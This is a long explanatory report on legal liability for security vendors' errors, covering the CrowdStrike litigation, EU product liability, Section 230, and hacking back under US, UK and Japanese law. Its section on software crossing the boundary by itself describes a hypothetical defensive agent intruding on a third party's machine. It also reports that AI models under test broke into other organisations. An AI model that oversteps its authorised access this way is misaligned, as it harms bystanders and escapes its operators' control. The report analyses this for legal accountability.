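Vendors have a reasonable argument for liability caps. A vendor that had to cover every customer's lost profits would charge much more, and customers know their own deadlines and can insure against missing them. The argument is less convincing when the customer is a small firm that can't negotiate the vendor's standard terms. A low cap also gives the vendor little financial reason to reduce false positives, other than the risk of losing customers.

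Courts don't enforce every liability cap. In Germany, a vendor can't exclude liability for deliberate harm in advance, and courts rarely accept standard terms that exclude it for gross negligence.

### Negligence and purely financial loss

Someone who has no contract with the vendor or operator can sue for negligence. They have to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a kind of loss that the law compensates.

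American judges sometimes explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose an on-call analyst would cost a firm 20,000 euros a year and prevent 80 mistaken overnight isolations that cost 500 euros each. The analyst would save 40,000 euros, so a firm that didn't hire one would be careless under this test. Courts seldom have such neat figures, and often look at what similar organisations do, much as the UK regulator compared Capita's response target with those of other monitoring services.

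Causation can be just as hard to prove. The firm might argue that the accountant could have phoned a colleague, or that her filing wasn't ready anyway. If an analyst examined the evidence and approved the isolation, the vendor can argue that the analyst's decision caused the harm. Human review may therefore reduce mistakes but leave the operator with more of the liability for any that still occur.

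The greatest obstacle to a negligence claim is usually that the loss is purely economic, meaning financial loss that doesn't result from an injury to the claimant or damage to their property. Courts in England and much of the United States seldom award compensation for such loss in negligence. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power cable to an English steelworks. The Court of Appeal awarded the steelworks £368 for metal damaged in its furnace and £400 for the profit on that metal, but refused another £1,767 for four batches it could have melted while the power was off.

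Like the idle furnace, the accountant's laptop is undamaged, so the losses from the missed deadline are purely financial. The answer might be different if the software had deleted her half-finished filing, but it is often unclear whether data count as property.

One reason for the rule is that a single mistake can cause financial losses to very many people. In a 1931 case about a careless audit, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". This concern is serious for vendors because one bad detection rule can reach millions of computers within minutes.

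Another reason is that businesses can use contracts to decide in advance who will bear such losses. But the 300 people who share a blocked mobile address have no contract with the operator that blocked them and may not know who it is.

A flagged person has a stronger negligence claim if somebody carelessly passes the flag on. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that an employer must take reasonable care when it writes a reference, and may have to compensate a former employee for purely financial loss if it does not. The accountant might have a similar claim if her firm relied only on her score of 84 when it told another employer that she was a security risk.

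In the EU, she may do better under data protection law. Article 82 of the GDPR entitles people to compensation for financial or other damage caused by a breach of the regulation, such as an unlawful automated decision. The Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that the person has to prove damage as well as a breach, but that the damage doesn't have to meet a minimum level of seriousness. A freelance bookkeeper could claim a lost fee. A salaried accountant who was only distressed might win very little, and neither would get anything if the isolation was lawful.

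### The CrowdStrike outage

The best-known dispute about a security vendor's liability began with a faulty update on 19 July 2024, when CrowdStrike sent new detection settings to Falcon, its software for monitoring individual devices. One setting relied on 21 inputs, but the program on customers' computers supplied only 20. When the program tried to read the missing input, it accessed invalid memory and Windows crashed.

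CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Staff had to repair many of them by hand. Neither a person nor the software had flagged these computers as compromised or triggered their containment.

Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights during the 2024 CrowdStrike outage. Associated Press' *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that the airline put its lost revenue and extra costs at $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer said its liability should be less than $10 million. If the lawyer is right, Delta would bear at least 98% of the loss it claims, unless someone else pays.

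Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court in October 2024. Its claims included breach of contract, gross negligence, computer trespass, fraud, product defects and deceptive business practices. In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe let Delta pursue gross negligence and computer trespass. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* reports that she dismissed the fraud, product liability and deceptive practices claims. But AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that she rejected only some of the fraud allegations.

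Gross negligence means a failure to take even slight care. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike released the update with almost no testing and sent it to everyone at once instead of in stages. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* notes that Ellerbe, in allowing the claim, cited a public admission by CrowdStrike's president that the company had done something "horribly wrong".

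The gross negligence claim may be Delta's best chance of getting past a cap on damages, because Georgia courts generally don't let a contract excuse gross negligence. But according to Transportation Today, the ruling suggests that the contract will limit any damages.

In its trespass claim, Delta says CrowdStrike installed an unauthorised "backdoor" in Delta's computers and used it to force the update through. If this argument succeeds, it could help other operators that restrict what a vendor may do. For example, a hospital might have a similar claim if it had exempted its medication server from automatic isolation and the vendor overrode the exemption.

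Judge Ellerbe didn't decide whether CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. At that stage, a Georgia judge can dismiss a claim only if it is certain to fail. CrowdStrike says that Delta refused its help and that Delta's flawed computer systems made the disruption worse. If CrowdStrike can prove this, it might owe less even if it was careless.

CrowdStrike said in its financial report for the quarter ending 30 April 2026 that the two sides were still gathering evidence. There appears to have been no judgment or settlement by early December.

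Passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have been less successful. Julio del Rio and others sued the company for negligence and public nuisance, seeking the cost of new flights, hotels and taxis, among other losses. Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025) explains that a federal court in Texas dismissed the case because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides such claims. The Act prevents states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.

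On 20 May 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of airline passengers' suit over the CrowdStrike outage. The passengers then asked the full court to reconsider (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). Because the dismissal relied on a law about airlines, it doesn't show how courts would treat claims by a hospital's patients or an accounting firm's clients.

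Passengers have made more progress against Delta itself. In January 2026 a federal judge let them pursue some claims that the court had dismissed, according to *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit* (Caulder, 2026). The accountant's client would probably also find it easier to sue the firm it hired than the vendor whose software the firm used.

Insurance has compensated some operators sooner than the courts have. *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (Insurance Business, 2026) reports that seven of United's insurers paid for its outage losses and that the airline is suing Homesite for the remaining $5 million. Homesite has asked a federal court to rule that it owes nothing, arguing that United would be recovering the same loss twice (Romero, *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered*, 2026).

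By the end of April 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $196 million in expenses related to the outage, after deducting the insurance payments it expected. That is about two-fifths of what Delta alone says it lost. CrowdStrike has also offered certain customers small settlements, which its insurers will cover in full.

Delta can argue fault relatively easily, because an update that crashes millions of computers is obviously faulty. Blaming a vendor for isolating one accountant's laptop is much harder, because even a sound detector makes some mistakes and the accountant's firm chose to let it act. The overly broad Microsoft Defender rule that removed DigiCert certificates from customers' machines is closer to Delta's case. A vendor that sends such a rule to everyone at once should expect questions about how it tested the rule.

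### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU will soon let some people claim against a vendor without proving that it was careless. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI and cloud software, but excludes free and open-source software that isn't supplied commercially.

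The directive compensates only natural persons, though an insurer that has paid someone can take over their claim. A company can't use a contract to limit its liability under the directive. The accountant could therefore ignore the liability cap in her employer's licence, but only if she showed that she had suffered a type of damage the directive covers.

These types are death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for work. Pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't qualify by themselves.

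| What happens because of defective security software | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A hospital server goes offline and a patient dies | Yes |
| Someone permanently loses family photos that the software deleted | Yes, for any resulting financial loss |
| The owner can restore the photos free of charge from a backup | Usually no, because there is no financial loss |
| The software deletes a client's tax file from a freelancer's laptop | No, because the file is for work |
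| The accountant can't use her laptop and misses a deadline | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| An airline cancels thousands of flights | No, because the airline isn't a natural person |

The directive treats mixed use oddly. If someone uses a laptop for both work and private life, the directive covers physical damage to the laptop but doesn't cover a file on it that serves both purposes, such as a contact list. According to its recitals, covering such data might lead to too many lawsuits.

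The directive leaves out most business losses because its purpose is to protect people's health, property and private data. Large companies can negotiate contracts and buy insurance, so they need its protection less. The exclusion is harder to justify for a freelance bookkeeper, who may have no more bargaining power than a consumer but can't claim for lost work files. National contract and negligence law still apply to these losses, and so does the GDPR where it covers them.

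The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A monitoring company that puts its name on another vendor's detector could therefore be liable as if it were the manufacturer. An operator usually isn't a manufacturer, but it may become one if it builds its own detector or substantially modifies someone else's.

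Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that there are essential gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models. The directive could narrow the gap in developers' liability in the EU by treating a model as a component of the agent, but only for the types of damage it covers.

A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. A court should consider how the product learns after release and how it foreseeably interacts with other products. A vendor that designs software that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, regardless of the philosophical debate about moral responsibility. A vendor also can't make an unsafe product acceptable just by warning customers about its errors.

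Under these rules, a false alarm isn't always a defect, since the public can't reasonably expect a detector to be perfect. A missed attack could also be evidence of a defect, because courts should consider whether a product designed to prevent damage, such as a smoke alarm, failed to prevent it.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

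- If the claim is plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence in a form that is easy to understand. The court must protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who can read the documents.
- The court presumes a defect if the vendor doesn't disclose the evidence, if the product breaks safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
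- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a patient dies after software isolates a hospital's medication server. The family could ask for the logs and testing records, and if these were too complex to settle the matter, they could try to show that a defect was likely. They wouldn't need to explain how the model calculated its score. The vendor might reply that the software worked properly and that the hospital had ignored advice to exempt the server.

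The vendor can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can remove this defence for some products. If an update under the vendor's control introduced the defect, the vendor generally can't avoid liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale. An intruder's involvement doesn't reduce what the vendor owes.

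People normally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to sue usually expires ten years after the product reached the market. The older rules still apply to a detector that was on the market before 9 December 2026. But if an update or the software's own learning substantially modifies the detector after that date, the detector counts as a new product under the directive.

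The directive probably wouldn't have helped most victims of the CrowdStrike outage. It wouldn't have covered Delta's losses, or the taxi and hotel bills of passengers who were only delayed. A passenger who suffered a medically recognised injury might have had a claim.

### When a detector calls a program malicious

In the United States, a security vendor may be immune from claims by a software maker that objects to how the vendor labelled its product. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230(c)(2)(B) also protects companies that give people "the technical means to restrict access" to material that the company or its users consider obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". Security vendors argue that the last category includes malicious software.

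The leading case in favour of security software makers is *Zango v. Kaspersky* (2009). Zango offered free videos and games to people who agreed to see advertisements. Kaspersky's security software classified Zango's programs as adware and blocked them, and Zango sued for interference with its business. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found Kaspersky immune because the law protects makers of security software as well as websites. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but warned that companies could abuse such broad immunity to block their competitors.

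In 2016 Malwarebytes classified two programs from its competitor Enigma as "potentially unwanted", and its software quarantined them. Enigma sued, saying that its products were legitimate and that Malwarebytes wanted to harm a rival. A district court dismissed the case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit reversed in 2019. It held that Section 230's immunity doesn't cover a company that blocks a competitor's software out of "anti-competitive animus". The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

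After Malwarebytes lost its immunity, Enigma still had to show that it had a valid claim. Its main claim was under the Lanham Act, which lets companies sue over false statements of fact in commercial advertising. The district court dismissed that claim because it considered the words "malicious" and "threat" opinions. In June 2023 the Ninth Circuit disagreed, as Winston & Strawn's *Potential Lanham Act Reverberations* (2023) explains. The majority held that when a security company uses these words about a competitor's program, they are "more a statement of objective fact than a non-actionable opinion".

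The majority's reasoning is persuasive where the label describes what a program does. An expert can test whether a program steals passwords or damages files, but most customers can't, so they rely on the vendor. A label such as "potentially unwanted" is easier to defend as an opinion because people want different things from their software. Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented, and MediaPost's *Court Revives Cybersecurity Company's Claims Against Competitor* quotes his view that all of these labels were opinions and couldn't support Enigma's claims.

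Malwarebytes then argued that its warnings weren't advertising. In June 2024 the district court refused to dismiss the case on that ground (Tushnet, 2024, *Is a free trial version “commercial speech”?*). Goldman's *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law* notes the importance of a green "upgrade now" button in Malwarebytes' software. A warning in a free product can help sell the paid version, especially if it persuades the customer to remove a competitor's program. The order allowed Enigma's claims to continue but didn't decide whether the labels were false.

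Goldman, a law professor who supported Malwarebytes' appeal to the Supreme Court, argues that these rulings are bad for cybersecurity. Vendors need to label dangerous programs quickly, and the makers of those programs could deter them by threatening a long lawsuit. Almost any maker of dubious software could also sell a supposed security tool and claim to be a competitor. But complete immunity would let a dominant vendor remove a rival's product from millions of computers with little risk of having to justify it. The exception seems defensible if courts require convincing evidence of an anti-competitive motive early in a case, before a vendor has spent years defending an honest label.

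The exception doesn't help most flagged people, because they don't compete with the vendor. It is unclear whether Section 230 would protect a vendor that isolated the accountant's laptop. The law protects tools that restrict access to objectionable "material", and the vendor would have to argue that "material" includes a suspected thief's connection. Even if the vendor had no immunity, the accountant would face the other obstacles to recovering her losses.

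| Claimant | Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Contract with the vendor | Caps on liability and exclusions for lost profits |
| Operator | Gross negligence claim against the vendor | Proof that the vendor failed to take even slight care |
| Operator | Its own insurance | Disputes about what the policy covers |
| Flagged person | Negligence | Courts rarely compensate purely financial loss |
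| Flagged person | GDPR compensation | Proof of both a breach and resulting damage |
| Flagged person | EU product liability | Lost work and work files don't count |
| Maker of software labelled malicious | US claims for false advertising or interference with business | Section 230 immunity, unless the vendor acted out of anti-competitive animus; then proof that the label was false |

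## Responses that reach into other people's systems

A firm that can't recover its losses in court may be tempted to go after the thief directly. Suppose the 3 a.m. login did come from a thief who had the accountant's password and used a dental clinic's hacked computer to copy 200 clients' tax files to a rented server. Suspending the accountant's account affects only a system the firm controls, but breaking into the server to delete the files is "hacking back", which is a crime in both the United States and the United Kingdom even though the files came from the firm.

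### Where self-defence ends

The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation to obtain information, and knowingly sending code or commands to damage one. The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 prohibits unauthorised access. It also prohibits unauthorised acts by someone who intends to impair a computer's operation or is reckless about doing so. Neither law makes a general exception for victims who want to stop an attack or recover their data.

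| What the firm does | US: Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | UK: Computer Misuse Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drops traffic from the thief's address | Lawful | Lawful |
| Gives the thief fake tax files | Lawful if everything happens on the firm's own systems | The same |
| Hides a beacon in a file, which the thief then steals | Disputed once the file leaves the network | Depends on what the beacon does on the other computer |
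| Deletes the stolen files from the rented server | Illegal without permission | Illegal without permission |
| Disables the clinic's computer | Illegal | Illegal |

A firm can lawfully drop traffic because it is only deciding what its own equipment accepts. Bystanders who share the blocked address may lose access, but they have no claim under hacking law because nobody has entered or altered their computers.

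The firm can also deceive the thief on the firm's own systems. *Cyber Offense* (Raghavan, Engelking and Tang, 2026) describes a company that catches criminals trying to trick its finance chief into paying them. The company builds a convincing website, asks the criminals to enter their bank details on it, and records their traffic and location. This is generally permissible, but if the website also installed software to record keystrokes on the criminals' computer, the company could break the CFAA and wiretapping law. A fake tax file that wiped any computer that opened it would be even harder to defend, and one of the firm's own employees might open it by mistake.

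A beacon is a hidden instruction that makes a file report its location when someone opens it. It is an ordinary alarm inside the firm's network, but after a theft it runs on someone else's computer, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that further reporting could violate the CFAA. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) mentions a possible defence, that the attacker consented to the beacon by taking the file. The clinic didn't take the file, so that defence wouldn't work against it.

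The UK offence of unauthorised access requires an intention to access a program or data on a computer. A beacon that only causes the thief's software to contact the firm, as many emails and web pages do, is therefore easier to defend than one that searches the thief's computer for a name. *On Hacking Back* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a legal analysis that places tactics that fall between defence and attack in a "legal gray area" and advises companies to use them only with government oversight or authorisation.

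The firm has a good moral claim to the stolen files, but that doesn't give it authority over the server. Under the UK act, access is unauthorised unless the person entitled to control it has consented. Deleting the files would probably also count as damage under the CFAA, which covers any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. Deletion might achieve little if the thief has other copies, and it could destroy evidence. The firm would do better to ask the hosting company to preserve the evidence and take the files offline.

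Disabling the clinic's computer is the clearest offence. The clinic could lose its appointment records, and it could sue under the CFAA. In the UK, intentionally or recklessly impairing a computer carries up to ten years in prison, or longer for the most serious damage.

Large companies have lawfully disabled attackers' machines by obtaining court orders. In 2020 Microsoft obtained an emergency order against the servers that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers. Google has since used court orders to take down dozens of domains belonging to IPIDEA, which routed traffic through home internet connections. Raghavan and colleagues recommend this approach. A judge sees the evidence before anyone acts, but a small accounting firm could seldom afford the case, and the order would come long after the theft.

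### What the 2015 act authorises

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 explicitly allows a private organisation in the United States to operate a "defensive measure" on its own systems "notwithstanding any other provision of law" (U.S. Code, *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*). With written consent, it may do the same on someone else's. A company that monitors the accountant's firm at night can therefore isolate one of the firm's laptops if the firm has agreed in writing. If the accountant owned the laptop, the firm would need her written consent to rely on the act.

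Under the act, a defensive measure is anything applied to a system that detects, prevents or mitigates a known or suspected threat. Because suspicion is enough, isolating an accountant's laptop can qualify even if she has done nothing wrong. The definition excludes any measure that destroys another party's system or data, makes them unusable, gives unauthorised access to them or substantially harms them, unless that party has consented.

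The digital rights group CDT reported in 2016 that many people feared the word "substantially" would permit lesser harms to outsiders. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) narrows that possibility by interpreting the definition to exclude any measure that enables unauthorised access, even one that does no substantial harm. The act also doesn't permit a defender to run code on another organisation's systems without authorisation, which seems to exclude most beacons in stolen files. The guidance has no legal force, but it shows how the Justice Department reads the law.

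A measure that falls outside the definition may still be legal, but the defender loses the act's permission and has to justify the measure under the CFAA and other laws. The act's separate protection from lawsuits covers monitoring and information sharing but not operating defensive measures, so a firm whose block harms someone may still have to defend itself in court.

The act is in force in early December 2026 but will expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it. Its original ten-year term ended on 30 September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and revived it more than once. A renewal signed in February 2026 applied retroactively and ran until the end of September (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026). A stopgap then extended the act to 11 December (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*,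 2026).

Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version of the annual defence bill would extend the act for ten years, but the Senate version wouldn't. Senator Rand Paul will support a long extension only with new limits on the federal cybersecurity agency, which he accuses of having threatened free speech. If the act lapsed, the accountant's firm could still isolate its own laptops, because the act isn't its only legal basis for doing so. But the firm would be less sure of its legal position when monitoring traffic or warning other firms about the thief.

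### Whether victims should be allowed to hack back

The practical argument for private counter-intrusion is that nobody else will help in time. According to *Can Private Sector Hackbacks Work* (2023), the government is often unwilling or unable to defend private networks, while the CFAA stops companies from doing more themselves. In 2017, the Heritage Foundation's *Next Steps for U.S. Cybersecurity in the Trump Administration* proposed a limited system of authorised counter-intrusion as an experiment that Congress would monitor and adjust.

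The moral argument compares the firm to someone who chases a thief down the street to recover a bag. The security researcher David Dittrich and the philosopher Kenneth Himma examined such comparisons in *Active Response to Computer Intrusions* (2005). They held that a person may use force in defence if it is proportionate, necessary to stop an attack or prevent its harm, and directed only at the immediate source. The defender also needs adequate reason to believe all these conditions hold.

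The accountant's firm would struggle to meet these conditions. Once the thief has copied the files, disabling the clinic's computer prevents little further harm, so it is closer to punishment than defence. The third condition is also hard to apply, because the traffic comes directly from the clinic's computer but the clinic isn't attacking anyone.

The philosopher Patrick Lin was more sympathetic to hacking back. In *Ethics of Hacking Back* (2016), he argued that the usual objections are less decisive than critics suppose, and compared hijacked computers to people who unintentionally spread an infection. A clinic that neglected its updates may bear some responsibility for what its computer does. But the comparison supports action by public authorities better than action by victims, because a neighbour who fears infection has no authority to quarantine others.

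Mistaken attribution is the most serious practical objection. If an attacker's route passes through three computers and an investigator identifies each correctly 90% of the time, they get the whole route right only about 73% of the time. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay accept that attribution has improved significantly, but attackers still plant false clues. AI agents may make tracing harder again. Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026), in *When AI Agents Attack*, describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where about 17,000 people controlled more than 1.5 million agent accounts. They argue that identity and accountability are much harder to establish at that scale.

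The accountant's original login was harmless, because she was only working late. If her firm had mistakenly struck back at the flagged address, it would have attacked her mobile carrier's equipment and perhaps disconnected hundreds of customers.

Even a correctly identified machine may belong to someone innocent. Attackers route their operations through computers belonging to companies, universities and individuals, and a rented server may run on hardware that many other customers also use. Aspen Digital's *So You Want to Hack Back* warns that a counterattack can also spread to connected networks not involved in the original attack.

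A response that reaches into an attacker's systems can provoke retaliation and escalate the conflict. When the FBI and its partners disrupted Flax Typhoon, a hacking operation based in China, the hackers flooded them with traffic. Raghavan and colleagues write that the hackers gave up only when they realised they were attacking the FBI. An accounting firm that responded in the same way wouldn't deter attackers as the FBI did.

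These objections are stronger against some measures than others. A beacon that reports an address and changes nothing does little harm if the file ends up at the clinic, so there is a reasonable case for legalising it. Disabling the machine could stop the clinic from treating patients, and the firm has no reliable way to know beforehand whether it would.

### American proposals and Japan's law

The best-known American proposal is the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019. It would have allowed beacons and given defenders a defence against prosecution for entering an attacker's network, provided they notified the FBI first. It wouldn't have stopped an innocent third party, such as a clinic, from suing. In *Delegating Hacking Back*, Stener says the bill failed both times because of concerns about attribution, foreign policy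 and immunity.

A 2025 bill, H.R. 4988, would go further by reviving letters of marque, the government licences that once allowed private ships to seize enemy vessels. The president could commission private parties to seize cybercriminals abroad, as well as their property. The bill went to a House committee.

In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised companies incentives to disrupt hostile networks, though the national cyber director said the administration wasn't asking them to conduct offensive operations. Waterman (2026) reports in *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* that by July a Senate committee had approved a pilot programme for private-sector hacking.

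On 12 August President Trump signed a memorandum on cybercrime from abroad. It directs the government to authorise vetted companies to spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal groups under federal oversight (Cooley, *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’*, 2026). The stated reason is that the government has made too little use of the private sector (Combs, *Will Trump's cyber-security plan allow private companies to 'hack back'?*, 2026). But the memorandum gives few details, according to Larson's *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* (2026).

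A memorandum can't change the CFAA, but the act exempts lawfully authorised investigative, protective and intelligence activity by government agencies, and Stener proposes using that exemption for contractors with security clearance. Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay caution that no court has decided whether it protects private companies working for the government. Even if it does, it wouldn't protect them from prosecution abroad. The memorandum also doesn't help the accountant's firm, which is neither vetted nor acting for the government.

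Japan has given similar powers to the state. Under legislation passed in May 2025, specially appointed police officers can enter and disable a server used in an attack if leaving it alone could seriously harm people or property. The prime minister can order the Self-Defence Forces to act against especially sophisticated foreign attacks on important systems. An independent commission must normally approve an operation in advance, but in an emergency officials can act first and notify the commission afterwards. If the server is abroad, the police must consult the foreign minister. The powers take effect in stages, with the full system due by 2027.

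Japan's arrangement is preferable for the owner of a hijacked computer, because someone with no stake in the stolen files normally checks the evidence before officials disable a server. Officials can disable the wrong server too, but a company that earns money from disrupting criminals has a financial reason to be confident in its own attribution.

### When software crosses the boundary by itself

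A defensive agent might hack back without anyone at the firm deciding that it should. Raghavan and colleagues imagine an agent that constantly scans its operator's network and may take certain measures against intruders. In their scenario, an attacker takes over a server that the network relies on. The agent treats the server as one more system to examine, follows the attacker across the network's boundary and acts against a third party's machine.

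If an employee did this deliberately, it would be a fairly simple case of unauthorised access. If an agent did it, a prosecutor would have to find a person with the required state of mind. The CFAA's ban on unauthorised access applies to intentional access. One of its provisions punishes damage caused recklessly, but only if the person intentionally gained unauthorised access. Under the UK act, recklessness about impairing a computer is similarly enough, but the person must know that what they are doing is unauthorised.

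The question became practical in 2026, when leading AI companies disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that OpenAI was the first to make such a disclosure, in July, about the Hugging Face intrusion mentioned earlier. Anthropic then reported intrusions at three organisations, and Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The companies described the incidents as unintended results of testing.

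Lawyers disagree about whether the companies could be prosecuted. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told Tucker that it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say the companies intended the intrusions. Even if an agent can intend something, Raj expects prosecutors to struggle to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, said the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tested its agents recklessly. FBI director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes.

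Raj's argument seems stronger on the wording of the CFAA's access offences, but it protects AI laboratories better than some defenders. A firm that tells its agent to disable any machine that attacks it intends to interfere with other people's computers, even if it doesn't know which ones. A firm that only tells its agent to "stop the attack" probably lacks that intention the first time the agent intrudes on someone else's computer. If the firm reads about the intrusion in its logs and changes nothing, a second will be much harder to excuse.

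If the firm's staff deliberately disable the clinic's computer, they commit a crime and the clinic can sue under the CFAA. If a poorly supervised agent does the same damage, there may be no crime, and the clinic would then have no CFAA claim, because that claim depends on a violation. It could still sue for negligence, though purely financial losses are usually hard to recover that way. Raghavan and colleagues think liability could fall on the network operator, the software developer and the organisation that deployed the agent.

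Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, offered Tucker the comparison of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The owner doesn't want the tiger to hurt anyone but knows it could. Traditional American and English law is stricter, since someone who keeps a dangerous wild animal generally has to pay for the harm it does even if they locked the cage.

A similar rule for agents that can break into computers would compensate the clinic without treating the firm as a criminal. It would also give the firm a reason to use technical controls to confine its agent to the firm's own network. As with a mistaken isolation, the firm can be held accountable for the limits it set even if nobody chose the particular act.

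### When a state's software acts

Intent matters less when a government runs the software. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001, the conduct of a state's organs counts as the state's conduct. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* that this holds whether a person or a machine carried out the act. If an autonomous system used by Japanese police disabled a hospital's server in Brazil, that would count as Japan's conduct.

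When a state works through people or groups that are neither part of it nor legally empowered to exercise its authority, it is normally responsible only if it directed or controlled the particular operation. In the *Nicaragua* case of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that financing and equipping a rebel group, and even helping to select its targets, wasn't enough. A company that the US government authorises to disrupt criminals might count as exercising state authority, and the United States could then be responsible even if the company's software exceeded its instructions.

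A state may take countermeasures against another state that has wronged it, but it acts at its own risk if it blames the wrong one. Software that strikes back within seconds leaves little time to check which state is responsible. To justify countermeasures against Japan, for example, Brazil would also have to show that Japan broke an international obligation, and states disagree about whether entering a foreign computer breaks one.

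Nayak and colleagues propose a test of whether a state has enough control over such a system. They score it from 0 to 1 on how well the state understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it (A):

control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A.

The required score rises with c, the probability that the most civilian-like target really is civilian, and equals 0.7c + 0.28 under the paper's assumptions. The paper's hypothetical well-governed defensive system scores 0.91, so it passes only if c is 0.90 or less. A target that is certainly civilian would require a score of 0.98. A system that disables attacking machines would often fail because many of those machines belong to clinics, universities and households.

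The weights are illustrative, and the test draws on the law of armed conflict, which doesn't govern ordinary cybercrime. The treaty wording that Nayak and colleagues propose would also excuse a state whose system passed the test but then acted outside its programmed limits. Under the existing articles, a state remains responsible when its organs exceed their authority, so the new wording could leave the hospital's country with a weaker claim than it has now.

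Holding an individual official criminally responsible is much harder. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) discusses the *Blaškić* case, in which an international appeals court held that a commander's awareness of some risk wasn't enough for criminal responsibility. The International Criminal Court's rules are broader, covering military commanders who should have known about their forces' crimes, but an autonomous system may produce no warning before it acts.

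Malik and colleagues would require governments to notify a legislative oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous system for offensive operations that could affect civilian infrastructure. They examined six such bodies, including those of the United Kingdom, the United States and Germany, and found that at most one could lawfully receive this notice today.

Their proposal exempts purely defensive tools, to avoid discouraging governments from protecting themselves. But a government could easily describe software that disables foreign servers as defensive. The exemption would be safer if it covered only software that acts on the government's own networks, or on networks whose owners have consented.
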